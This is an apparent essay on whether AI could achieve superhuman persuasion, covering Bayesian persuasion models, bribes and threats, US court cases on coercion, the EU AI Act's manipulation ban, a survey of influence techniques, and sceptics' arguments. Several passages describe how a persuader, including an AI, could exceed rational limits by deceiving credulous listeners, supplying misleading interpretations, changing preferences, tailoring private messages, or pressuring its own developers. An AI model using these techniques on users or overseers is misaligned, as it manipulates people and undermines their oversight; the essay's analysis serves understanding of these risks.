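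No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60%. A rational person can't expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction, because if she expected to be more convinced tomorrow, she should already be more convinced today. So the judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her starting belief, which is 0.3. Suppose she convicts in a share C of cases. Her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the rest, so her average belief is at least 0.5 × C. Since that average is 0.3, C can be at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%. More generally, when the receiver wouldn't act without persuasion, the highest possible chance that she acts is her prior belief divided by the belief she needs to act.

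For harder problems, Kamenica and Gentzkow graph the sender's expected payoff at each belief the receiver might hold, then find the lowest concave curve that is never below that graph. The curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve. The prosecutor's graph is a step, at 0 until the judge's belief reaches 0.5 and at 1 from then on. The curve over it rises in a straight line from the origin to the top of the step, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

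As long as the judge updates rationally and keeps the same preferences, a prosecutor far cleverer than any human would also get a conviction 60% of the time. Some people are much harder to persuade than this judge. Suppose a guard thinks there is a 1% chance that a stranger's story is true, and will open the gate only if she is at least 90% sure. On average, she will open it at most about 1.1% of the time, whoever the stranger is.

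The ceiling also applies when the information is about a threat. Kamenica describes a model of Edward Lazear's in which police patrol some miles of a road and drivers decide where to speed. Suppose there are 30 officers for 100 miles, and the fine is twice what speeding on a mile is worth to a driver, so drivers slow down wherever the chance of a patrol is at least one in two. These numbers are invented to match the courtroom example. If the officers spread out at random, the chance is 30% everywhere and everyone speeds. If they always patrol the same 30 miles, drivers slow down on those 30. If the police announce that all the officers will be somewhere within a particular 60 miles, drivers slow down on all 60. To slow drivers down on the whole road with the same number of officers, the police would have to raise the fine, which changes the incentives.

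### Adding a payment

Kamenica and Gentzkow don't let their prosecutor pay the judge. Suppose we extend their example so that he promises her an amount t whenever she convicts, measured in the same units as her satisfaction at a correct verdict. If she believes the defendant is guilty with probability p, her expected payoff is p + t from convicting and 1 − p from acquitting. She convicts when p is at least (1 − t)/2, so the payment lowers the belief she needs. With t = 0.2 she needs only 0.4, and the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve rises to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. With t = 0.4 she needs only 0.3, which is her initial belief, so she convicts everyone without any evidence.

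Whether the prosecutor should pay the judge depends on v, the value he places on a conviction, measured in the same units as the judge's payoffs. If he pays t per conviction, he obtains convictions for a share 0.6/(1 − t) of defendants and gains v − t from each, so his average gain per defendant is 0.6(v − t)/(1 − t). Raising t increases this average if v is above 1 and reduces it if v is below 1.

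| Payment (t) | Belief needed to convict | Convictions | Prosecutor's gain if v = 0.5 | Prosecutor's gain if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 75% | 0.225 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.10 | 1.60 |

So a prosecutor who values convictions at less than 1 should only talk, and one who values them at more than 1 can simply pay. (He could also run the original investigation and pay the judge a full unit whenever it says "innocent". That happens 40% of the time, so it costs him the same 0.4 on average and he gains nothing by it.)

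The middle row bears on the question the Manifold market's creator couldn't answer, which was whether the AI or the cash would persuade people. Evidence alone gets 60 convictions out of 100. A payment of 0.2 alone gets none, because the judge still needs a belief of 0.4 and has only 0.3. Together they get 75. The payment adds 15 convictions if it is counted after the evidence and none if it is counted first, so insisting on one answer seems too simple.

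The model suggests that persuasion could be measured by the bribes it makes unnecessary. To get 60 convictions out of 100 with no evidence, the prosecutor would have to pay the judge 0.4 units in each of 60 cases, or 24 units in total. The investigation gets the same result without any payment, so it is worth 24 units to him. In principle, any persuader could be measured this way, but this requires knowing the target's price, and people are bad at reporting their own.

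### What economists have proved about combining the two

Li (2017), in *A model of Bayesian persuasion with transfers*, studied a sender who first produces information about an action and then offers money for taking it. Li found that limiting the payments may lead the sender to produce more information. The same happens in the courtroom example, where a prosecutor who values convictions highly but can't pay for them has to investigate instead.

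Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019) proved in *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* that high enough payments can make any recommendation worth following. The payment only has to cover what the receiver loses by following the advice instead of choosing for herself. If the prosecutor always recommends conviction, the judge is right 30% of the time by obeying and 70% of the time by always acquitting, so the payment needed is 0.4, as before. The paper also shows that when all the actions look alike beforehand and the sender can't charge the receiver, the best scheme is either the one that uses no payments or the one the sender would choose if payments could run in both directions.

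Neither result covers people who deal with each other repeatedly. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) does, using the example of Uber, which controls both what its drivers earn and how much they can see about a trip before accepting it. In the model, Uber knows which rides are good, and drivers want to refuse the bad ones. It costs Uber k to make a driver one unit better off. If k is close to zero, Uber can get whatever it wants, and if k is very large, it can only persuade. Luo proves that there is always a best plan in which Uber pays a driver only as a last resort, once it has committed to telling her everything from then on. In the Uber example, this plan is a loyalty programme in which new drivers get selective information, and promoted drivers get full information plus extra money for rides they would rather refuse. Paying is worthwhile if an accepted ride is worth more than k to Uber.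 When k is 1, this threshold is the same as the prosecutor's break-even point of v = 1.

The reasoning behind the theorem complicates Kamenica's division. Drivers make better choices when they know more, so Uber can reward a driver for taking a bad ride today by promising her better information tomorrow. That promise is an incentive because it attaches a reward to a choice, but the reward consists entirely of information. A persuader with no money can therefore have leverage over people by knowing things they want to know.

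A sender can also use money to make his claims more believable without paying the listener. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) considers a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective but would recommend it either way. Unlike the prosecutor, he can't commit to honest disclosure, so the customer ignores him. If he guarantees a refund, recommending a defective product costs him money, so the customer has a reason to listen. Geffner also allows him to promise to burn money if the product turns out to be defective, which doesn't directly benefit the customer. With the right lottery over such promises, burning money alone lets him do as well as a sender who could commit to disclosure.

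A guarantee requires somebody to verify the truth afterwards and enforce the promise. Where that is possible, a persuader who can afford to stake money on their claims will be more convincing than one who can't, so resources still matter even when bribes are banned. A comparison between persuaders with equal resources would have to give both the same ability to offer guarantees.

### Promises and threats

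The prosecutor could also threaten the judge. If he can make her worse off by 0.4 whenever she acquits, she needs a belief of only 0.3 to convict, the same as with the payment. In simple cases, a $100 reward and a $100 punishment have the same effect on behaviour, which *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) calls incentive equivalence.

Schelling (1980) observed in *Randomization of Promises and Threats* that someone who makes a promise has to carry it out if it works, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out if it fails. The prosecutor who promises 0.4 has to pay it after every conviction. If he threatens the judge instead and the judge always gives in, he never has to do anything, so the threat is better for him than either talking or paying, however little he values a conviction. He also doesn't have to be careful about the threat's size, because a larger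 threat costs him nothing extra if it works, whereas he would have to pay the full amount of a promise that was larger than necessary.

Someone with only one means of punishment can also threaten many people. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest imagine a dictator with a single bullet who enslaves the whole world by visiting people one at a time. Each person would rather submit than be shot, so the dictator still has the bullet for the next visit. This works only if the victims know the order in which the dictator will visit them and cannot coordinate. A briber would need a new bribe for each person.

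Threats can fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the target cares about, or the target may not have understood. Schelling concluded that this possibility favours the smallest threat that will work, and that a threatener can shrink a threat by making the punishment uncertain. If the target would gain 1 by defying the threat but lose X if punished, the threatener only needs to threaten punishment with a probability just above 1/(1 + X). If X is 4, that is slightly more than one chance in five.

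The asymmetry is a problem for the Manifold creator's idea of counting dollars spent per unit of persuasion. A successful blackmailer spends almost nothing, so this measure would mistake their leverage for exceptional skill at persuasion. Separating the two requires counting all the resources a persuader holds, including those they never use.

### Room below the ceiling

In the courtroom example, anyone who can do the algebra reaches the ceiling, so a superhuman persuader could do no better. Real persuaders usually fall short of it. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes the sender knows the receiver's preferences perfectly, which is rarely true. If the judge needs to be 60% sure to convict, a prosecutor who aims to make her 50% sure gets no convictions. One who aims for 90% gets convictions in 33% of cases, and one who knows her threshold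 gets them in 50%. A system that had read everything the judge ever wrote might do much better than a human prosecutor while still following the model's rules.

Finding the most persuasive argument can also be hard, even for someone who knows the audience well. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that choosing which evidence to disclose, or how to frame public evidence, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. More computing power could therefore help a persuader, but the result concerns the worst case, and a persuader seldom needs the best possible framing.

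### Ways through the ceiling

Other assumptions matter more, because a persuader can exceed the ceiling when they fail. In the LessWrong post *Bayesian Persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model could help people learn from AI systems that might also manipulate them. One reply warned that an AI might get the judge to do something other than Bayesian updating. Another noted that the model assumes a truthful expert, and said that getting an AI to tell the truth is the bigger challenge.

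Lying doesn't raise the ceiling by itself. A rational judge who knows that the prosecutor may lie discounts what he says, and her beliefs still average out to her prior. He exceeds the ceiling only if she trusts him more than she should. Humans often make this mistake, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what a skilled liar can achieve with a credulous audience.

A sender can succeed even when the receiver reasons well. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) examines people who don't simply maximize their expected utility, and gives conditions under which a sender can get the action he wants every time. For example, a traveller who hates uncertainty might take a bus she knew was on time or one she knew was ten minutes late, but not one that might be either. An honest announcement every morning gets her on the bus every day, although she would never have taken it without one.

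A persuader can also change what people think the evidence means without changing the evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who offer an interpretation of facts that everyone already knows. The receiver adopts the interpretation if it makes those facts look more likely than her own did.

In the courtroom example, again with invented numbers, suppose the judge thinks that half of all defendants stay calm under questioning, whether or not they are guilty. This one stayed calm. The prosecutor tells her that guilty people always stay calm and that only 3/7 of innocent people do. His account puts the chance of seeing a calm defendant at 60%, which fits what happened better than her 50%, so she accepts it. Her belief in guilt rises to 0.5 and she convicts. If the defendant had been nervous, the prosecutor would have said the same thing about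 nerves. The two stories contradict each other, but she hears only one, and he gets a conviction every time.

A story can still move her only so far. To make her 90% sure, he would have to say that innocent people almost never stay calm. Under that story, the chance of seeing a calm defendant would have been only one in three, so she would keep her own view. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this a trade-off between fit and movement. It protects listeners least when the truth itself fits badly, as it does when the data contain a lot of randomness, and they find that a wrong interpretation often wins in such cases. They also find that a persuader with many listeners does better by sending each a tailored private message, which a chatbot can do more easily than a politician addressing a crowd.

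Aina shows that a persuader can supply interpretations before knowing what the listener will see. For example, a politician can announce before an election that a win will prove his popularity and a loss will prove fraud.

Rivals make this kind of persuasion harder. A defence lawyer could tell the judge that everyone stays calm under questioning, which fits the facts perfectly and implies nothing about guilt. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, competition tends to push persuaders towards interpretations like this one, which explain the facts so well that they leave beliefs almost unchanged. This resembles the thermostat that the Manifold creator described. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) argues that if each side could keep introducing new facts, the listener might switch back and forth forever. In the paper's model, however, she never returns to a story once someone has debunked it, so she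 eventually reaches the truth if somebody stands to gain from exposing each false part. Both accounts require a rival persuader, and someone talking to a chatbot at home may not have one.

A persuader can also change preferences. Suppose the prosecutor describes the victims of freed criminals so movingly that the judge comes to regard freeing a guilty person as 7/3 times as bad as convicting an innocent one. She now needs only a 0.3 probability of guilt to convict, and she convicts everyone. In the equations this is indistinguishable from a payment of 0.4, but the prosecutor has only changed what she cares about, as Irving did when he charmed Tonya. The ceiling doesn't apply to persuaders who can do this, and economists who hold preferences fixed can't say how far such persuasion could go.

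A promised payment works only if the receiver believes it will be made. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that anyone who promises a reward will be tempted to keep it once the other person has complied. If the prosecutor offers 0.4 and the judge thinks there is an even chance that he will pay, the offer is worth 0.2 to her and he needs evidence again. He could try to talk her into trusting him, as a bluffer would, but if she is rational, his assurances can't on average raise her belief that he will pay, because that belief follows the same rule as her belief in the defendant's guilt.

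## How law and ordinary usage draw the line

American courts have spent decades deciding whether speakers made threats in disputes about unions, censorship and elections. They mostly look at whether the speaker controls the consequence they mentioned, and whether that consequence depends on what the listener does. Unlike economic modellers, who choose who controls the payoffs, judges have to work it out from letters, speeches and private meetings, usually after the speaker has denied threatening anyone. Courts agree much less about promised benefits.

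### Predictions and threats

American labour law forbids employers to restrain or coerce workers who want to form a union, but employers may argue against one. Section 8(c) of the National Labor Relations Act protects the expression of "any views, argument, or opinion" as long as it contains "no threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". The speech it protects is close to persuasion in the narrow sense, since it excludes promises of reward as well as threats.

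An employer who says that a union would close the factory might be giving an opinion about the business or making a threat. The U.S. Supreme Court had to tell these apart in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), which settled several disputes between employers and the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the National Labor Relations Act. One employer, Sinclair, had told its workers that its finances were precarious. It also made what were, taken literally, forecasts: the "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike to get what it wanted, a strike would probably shut the plant, and the workers would then have great difficulty finding other jobs.

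The Supreme Court held that an employer may forecast the effects of a union only if the forecast is based on objective fact and those effects are "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". If he implies that he might act purely on his own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, he is making a threat. Sinclair had no support for its assumption that the union, which hadn't yet made any demands, would have to strike. It also admitted having no basis for blaming unions for other closures in the area. The Court therefore upheld the Board's finding that Sinclair had threatened its workers.

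This is stricter than Nozick's distinction between warnings and threats, because an employer who sincerely believes that a union will close the plant still needs evidence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1969) read the decision as describing two faults. An employer may threaten to inflict harm deliberately, or he may predict harm outside his control without good grounds. The first is leverage, while the second misleads workers about what a union would bring and so counts as persuasion in the narrow sense. A labour board can treat the two alike because either can spoil an election, but a researcher measuring an AI system's persuasive ability would have to separate them.

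The Supreme Court also allowed an employer to announce that he had already decided to close the plant if the union won. This exception is odd because the employer controls the closure and makes it depend on how the workers vote, which is a clear case of leverage. An employer who is still undecided may not even hint at closing. Perhaps the idea was that workers would want to know about a settled decision, but it would probably frighten them at least as much as a hint would.

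A footnote in *Gissel* cites some evidence that the effects of this kind of threat last. Pollitt studied 20,153 union elections held between 1960 and 1962, of which 267 were rerun. Where the employer had threatened to close or move the plant, the union won only 29% of the reruns. Where the employer had threatened to cut benefits or refuse to deal with the union, the union won 75%. Employers may have been more likely to threaten closure when the business was in trouble, so the threats may not explain the whole gap. Still, the figures suggest that a threat can keep influencing workers after an official ruling against it.

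### Who is speaking

The Supreme Court explained in *Gissel* that workers depend on their employer for a living, so they notice implications that "a more disinterested ear" would dismiss. The speaker's power matters in the same way when officials pressure private companies. American officials may forcefully criticize a book or a lobby group, but the First Amendment forbids them to use the power of their office to suppress either one.

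The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered objectionable for people under 18. The commission asked for his "cooperation" and told him that the police had the lists too. In one notice it wrote, "Cooperative action will eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution". A police officer usually visited him soon after a notice arrived. The distributor stopped filling orders for the listed публications, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. Rhode Island's attorney general later conceded that several of the books weren't legally obscene.

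The commission could not ban or prosecute anything. It argued that it only exhorted booksellers and told them their legal rights, which would have made it like the passer-by who mentions a gunman round the corner. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because, although the distributor could legally have ignored the notices, his compliance "was not voluntary". People don't lightly disregard thinly veiled threats from officials who can have them prosecuted. So a speaker can control a consequence indirectly, by influencing whoever would carry it out.

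The opinion listed the commission's informal methods as "coercion, persuasion, and intimidation", as if persuasion were also an offence. The majority opinion in a similar case in 2024 quoted this passage but replaced the last two items with an ellipsis. By then the test depended on persuasion being the lawful alternative to coercion.

That later case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), involved a more tactful official. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and was investigating policies sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. In February 2018, shortly after a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she told them that she would be less interested in unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped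 insuring gun groups. She then wrote to all the insurers and banks she regulated, encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA and manage their "reputational risks". Lloyd's ended its dealings with the NRA the following month.

Several appeals courts had been using four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion in such cases:

1. the speaker's choice of words and tone;
2. whether the speaker has regulatory authority;
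3. whether the listener perceived a threat;
4. whether the speaker referred to adverse consequences.

No single factor is decisive. The appeals court applied the factors to Vullo's case and found nothing wrong. It thought her letters were even-handed in tone and her meeting with Lloyd's was ordinary law enforcement. The Supreme Court accepted the same factors but unanimously reached the opposite conclusion, assuming, as the law required at that stage, that the NRA's account was true. It held that the lower court was wrong to consider each piece of evidence separately, and should have asked whether a reasonable person, seeing everything in context, could have understood Vullo to be threatening official action in order to punish or suppress speech. The justices observed that a club would react differently to a stern letter from a federal prosecutor than to one from an out-of-state school board.

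It seems right to judge the whole situation, but then the factors don't help much in deciding a case, as Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion. The listener's reaction is especially hard to interpret. Companies were already abandoning the NRA after Parkland, some presumably because they disliked it or feared their customers did. The NRA says that the chairman of Lockton, which administered its policies, called to say Lockton was leaving to avoid "losing [its] license". That call came two days before Vullo met Lloyd's. If the account is accurate, Lockton was responding to what a regulator already investigating it might do, and Vullo's later speeches and letters did not cause it to leave.

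Coercion isn't always unlawful. Justice Jackson wrote in her *Vullo* concurrence that governments enforce most laws by threatening penalties, so showing that an official coerced a company doesn't by itself show that the official violated anyone's right to speak. A classification of influence by AI should therefore use only the legal test for whether coercion occurred, not the test for whether it was unlawful.

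Vullo never had to answer the allegations at trial. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reported that the appeals court gave her qualified immunity when it reconsidered the case. Qualified immunity protects officials who haven't violated clearly established law. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's appeal in February 2026.

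### Promises

Vullo's alleged proposal to Lloyd's sounds more like an offer than a threat. Lloyd's later admitted breaking insurance law, so the proposal would have left it better off than ordinary enforcement. The Supreme Court said it didn't matter whether she had made a threat or offered an inducement, since either can be coercive. It quoted the federal government's lawyer, who saw no constitutional difference between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way".

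This rule makes sense for regulators, because a regulator who wants to make a threat can usually find some breach and offer to overlook it. It would be strange to apply it to politicians, who routinely promise voters things when they campaign.

*Brown v. Hartlage*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1982, concerned a Kentucky law that barred candidates from promising anyone money or any "other thing of value" in return for their vote. In 1979 Carl Brown, who was running for county commissioner, announced at a televised press conference that he would take a lower salary if he won. He withdrew the pledge after learning that it might be illegal. He won by 93,826 votes to 83,675, and the man he had beaten went to court. Kentucky's judges reasoned that a lower salary would mean lower taxes, so Brown had offered every taxpayer money for a vote. A state appeals court declared his election void.

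The Supreme Court reversed this. It agreed that a state may ban the buying of votes, and that such a bargain isn't protected as speech just because it is made in words. But it gave several reasons why Brown's promise was different. He had made it openly, where his opponent and the voters could criticize it. The money would come from public funds, not his own pocket, and other officials would have to approve the change. All taxpayers would benefit, including those who voted against him. The promise also depended on his winning a majority, not on how any particular person voted.

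The last two reasons seem to matter most for defining persuasion. Somebody who sells a vote for $20 gets the money only by voting as agreed. A taxpayer in Brown's county would have received the same tiny saving whichever way he voted, unless the election had come down to a single ballot. Brown was telling voters what he would do in office, and his pledge barely changed the consequences of each person's own vote. On Manifold, the donors' pledges also went to other people, but one man alone decided the outcome, so the pledges made a real difference to the consequences of his choice.

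This can't be the whole explanation, because an employer's promise to his workers can have the same structure. Suppose he promises everyone a raise if the union loses the election. Like Brown's promise, this one depends on the majority, and each worker would get the raise however he or she voted. Section 8(c) still doesn't protect it. One difference is that the employer would be paying with his own money. Another, which the Supreme Court drew in *Gissel*, is that workers depend on their employer, whereas a voter choosing legislators "may be freer to listen more objectively". So the law treats the same promise as legitimate argument or illegitimate pressure depending on how much power the speaker already has over the audience.

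The Supreme Court hesitated to formulate a test in *Brown*. It said that the nature of the promise, its conditions, the size of the audience and the group who would benefit might all matter in a harder case. Brown also couldn't have kept his promise, because Kentucky law fixed commissioners' salaries before the election and barred changes during their term. The Court treated this as an honest mistake and thought that overturning elections for such mistakes would deter candidates from speaking. If Brown had known he couldn't keep the promise, he would have been in much the same position as the liar who promises $10,000.

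### Hidden influence by AI

In all these American cases the audience knew who wanted what from them. European lawmakers drafting AI rules worried more about influence that people don't notice. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that the ban covers these techniques only if they have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban began to apply on 2 February 2025. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that two days later the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban.

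The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a system persuades lawfully when it presents arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions, and explains its objectives and how it works. Advertising that uses AI to match people's preferences is "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, provided it avoids the banned techniques and doesn't exploit vulnerabilities.

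This line depends little on who controls the consequences. An AI that openly offered an engineer $10,000 for a password, and paid, wouldn't have hidden its aim or deceived anyone. Article 5(1)(a) might not cover this, though laws against bribery probably would. A separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation might apply if the engineer were desperate for money. The guidelines also set no limit on how effective lawful persuasion may be, so they offer little protection against superhuman persuasion in the narrow sense. A system that stated its purpose and then gave honest arguments that almost nobody could resist would still fit their description of lawful persuasion.

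Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation. DLA Piper reads the guidelines the same way, despite the word "purposefully" in the statute. Dropping intent makes sense because, although labour boards consider what an employer meant as well as what the workers understood, it is often unclear what a chatbot means, or whether it means anything. But without intent, regulators have to recognize a manipulative technique by how it works or what it does to people. DLA Piper also reports that uses unlikely to cause significant harm generally fall outside the ban, so a system could trick someone into buying a slightly worse toaster without violating the ban, even though philosophers would still call that manipulation.

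### What people call persuasion

Judges and regulators have institutions to protect, so their categories may not match what the words ordinarily mean. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, studied how people in the UK apply those words. They screened 2,129 publications and listed 42 techniques people use to influence one another in conversation, from telling a story to making threats. The main study used 40 of these because participants in a pilot study didn't understand the other two, conceding an argument and withdrawing a claim.

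The researchers recruited 182 people through an online panel and excluded 18 who gave every technique the same score, leaving 164 people aged 18 to 79. Participants imagined someone trying to get them to do something they might be reluctant to do, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from their employer. They rated each technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated how harmful it was, how hidden the speaker's intentions would be, how well it would work on them and how much choice they would have.

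| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harmfulness (1 to 7) | How hidden (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.54 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 |
| Exchanging favours | 3.33 | 3.16 | 3.01 |
| Promising rewards | 3.53 | 3.06 | 2.76 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 |
| Peer pressure | 4.87 | 4.60 | 2.66 |
| Stating contractual terms | 5.04 | 4.42 | 2.98 |
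| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 |

Participants agreed with the courts about the extremes, placing logical reasons nearest to persuasion and threats nearest to coercion. Material leverage explains only some of the ratings in between. Participants may have found contractual terms fairly coercive because the speaker could enforce them, but they gave nearly the same rating to peer pressure, where a person may lose no more than a friend's good opinion. Perceived harm fits the ratings better, since the techniques that participants thought closer to coercion were generally those they thought more harmful.

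Two results contradict common definitions. The participants thought the speaker's intentions were most hidden in gentle techniques such as humour and friendliness and most obvious in threats, whereas many philosophers describe manipulation as hidden and persuasion as open. And when Muir and colleagues grouped the ratings statistically, they found two clusters, one for persuasion and one that combined manipulation with coercion. The clusters barely differed in how much choice people thought they would have, which most theories of coercion treat as essential. Participants also expected threats to work less well on them than logical reasons. They may have been overconfident, as people often are about their own resistance to scams, so their answers are better evidence of how they use the words than of what would influence them.

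The study has limits even as a survey of usage. Participants read dictionary definitions of persuasion, manipulation and coercion before they rated anything, and the scale put manipulation in the middle, so an average near 4 may hide disagreement among them. For example, simply making a request averaged 3.52, almost the same as promising rewards, but participants' ratings of requests varied far more. All of them lived in the UK and judged imaginary conversations between people, so the results may not apply to other countries or to chatbots.

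Ratings of promised rewards were divided. In the clustering, 85 went with persuasion and 68 with manipulation and coercion, too even a split for the researchers to assign the technique to either group. Exchanging favours was just as ambiguous. The scenario may have made people suspicious, since a reward for stealing from an employer sounds worse than a discount on a purchase. But if people are this divided after reading the same definitions, a writer can't rely on the ordinary meaning of "persuasion" to decide whether superhuman persuasion includes bribes.

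## Arguments over whether superhuman persuasion is possible

Even after deciding whether bribes count as persuasion, a writer still has to say how persuasive something must be to count as superhuman. Many people who argue about whether superhuman persuasion is possible don't set this threshold, and some of them don't actually disagree.

### Three senses of "superhuman"

In the weakest sense, a superhuman persuader is more persuasive than a typical person, which is a low bar because few people put much effort into becoming persuasive. In a stronger sense, it is more persuasive than the best humans, such as the most successful campaigners and salespeople. In the strongest sense, it can persuade almost anyone to do almost anything. Chess programs have long been superhuman in the first two senses, since they overtook club players and then world champions. To be superhuman in the strongest sense,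 a chess program would have to be able to win from any position, even one move from being checkmated, which is impossible.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used "superhuman" only in something close to its strongest sense. The document tracked abilities that might make OpenAI's models catastrophically dangerous, and graded each from low to critical. At the medium level, a model persuades about as well as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. At the high level, it matches a "country-wide change agent". At the critical level, the only one OpenAI called a superhuman threat, it can get "almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". A model slightly better than the most persuasive person alive would presumably have rated no more than high.

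The phrase about natural interest also means that a system that simply paid people large bribes wouldn't reach the critical level, because people who accept such bribes are usually serving their own interests.

OpenAI said it would not release a model that rated above medium risk after safeguards, or continue developing one that rated above high. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It doesn't say which of these tests persuasion failed. OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal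 in particular. One commentator inferred that OpenAI regarded persuasion as a mundane and reversible problem, and doubted that it would stay that way. The new measures do seem better suited to cheaply produced propaganda than to a system that could persuade its own developers.

Altman's 2023 forecast of superhuman persuasion, quoted by The Decoder, shows how easily the senses of the term get confused. The results that Import AI reported in June 2026 partly support the forecast if he meant outperforming skilled humans, but not if he meant his own company's critical level, because people who give more to charity after a conversation aren't necessarily acting against their interests. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they object that nobody could talk a devoted mother into hurting her child. This rules out only the strongest sense, and an AI could swing an election without having that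 ability.

### Ten words and half the pieces

The economist Bryan Caplan told an 80,000 Hours podcast he was confident that even "the most incredible intelligence of the universe" couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way." Caplan takes AI seriously. He changed his mind about it when GPT-4 got an A on his labour economics exam, about three months after an earlier model had got a D.

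Most people will agree with Caplan, as his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, immediately did. But his example combines a very short message with about the worst outcome a listener could choose, so it counts only against an extreme version of the strongest sense. A fraudster needs only a bank transfer and can spend three months in conversation to get it, and human fraudsters succeed at this quite often. Wiblin then raised a different worry, that AI systems no cleverer than a clever person could copy themselves until they outnumbered us. Caplan said this didn't worry him as long as humans programmed the systems to serve human ends.

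A LessWrong writer who is inclined to agree with Caplan argues more generally that superior intelligence can't always make up for having fewer moves available. A chess program far stronger than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces. The writer thinks an AI that can only send text is similarly limited, and could obviously get much further if it also had legs and a gun. Using text alone, it could surely convince someone in five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4, but would struggle to persuade someone in 500 words to murder their grandmother.

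The gun is irrelevant to persuasion in the narrow sense, since an AI that used one would be using force. The rest of the argument shows that a big enough handicap can cancel an advantage in skill, but not that being limited to text is such a handicap. That surely depends on how much text there is and who reads it. Five hundred words give an AI little opportunity to persuade a wary stranger. But *slightly super persuasion will do* points out that AI companies can already reach almost a billion people through their chatbots, and a commenter added that AI can use images, video and sound as well as words. People who talk to a chatbot every day also tell it a lot about themselves.

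The economists' ceiling is a firmer limit, but it applies only to listeners who reason well and keep the same preferences.

### What an AI has to offer

The LessWrong writer also suspects that much human persuasion is really exchange. An employer can offer money and status, someone in a bar can offer the prospect of romance, and even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a cool car. An AI with no money and no body can't offer any of these, and it isn't good at punishing people either. The writer's mother can persuade the writer to send flowers on Mother's Day partly because she would otherwise be sad the next time they met, whereas anyone can end a conversation with Claude by closing the laptop.

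The objection on Manifold was that an AI with $10,000 would succeed because of the money. The objection here is that an AI without the money would fail. Both may be true, but the second is awkward for sceptics. If successful human persuaders get most of their results by offering something in exchange, they are less skilled at talking than their records suggest. In a comparison where neither side could offer anything, they would lose much of their advantage and be easier for an AI to beat.

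The writer also concedes that an intelligent system has good advice to give. Many people already seem to run their lives on Claude's advice, and an AI that ran a company or a government better than any human could would have a lot of influence without being especially good at persuasion. If the system gives its advice freely and people come to trust it, that trust helps it persuade them in the narrow sense. If it withholds advice until they do what it wants, it is using leverage, much like Uber with its drivers. The argument from exchange is therefore weak when applied to systems that people already depend on.

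### Vigilance

Some sceptics think that listeners' resistance limits how persuasive anything can be. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, draws on work by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and his colleagues, who argue that people are "epistemically vigilant", meaning that evolution has primed us to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have our interests at heart. That would explain why advertising and propaganda usually have little or no effect on people's attitudes. McKenna concludes that influencing people may be inherently difficult, so even technology we can't yet foresee might not make it much easier.

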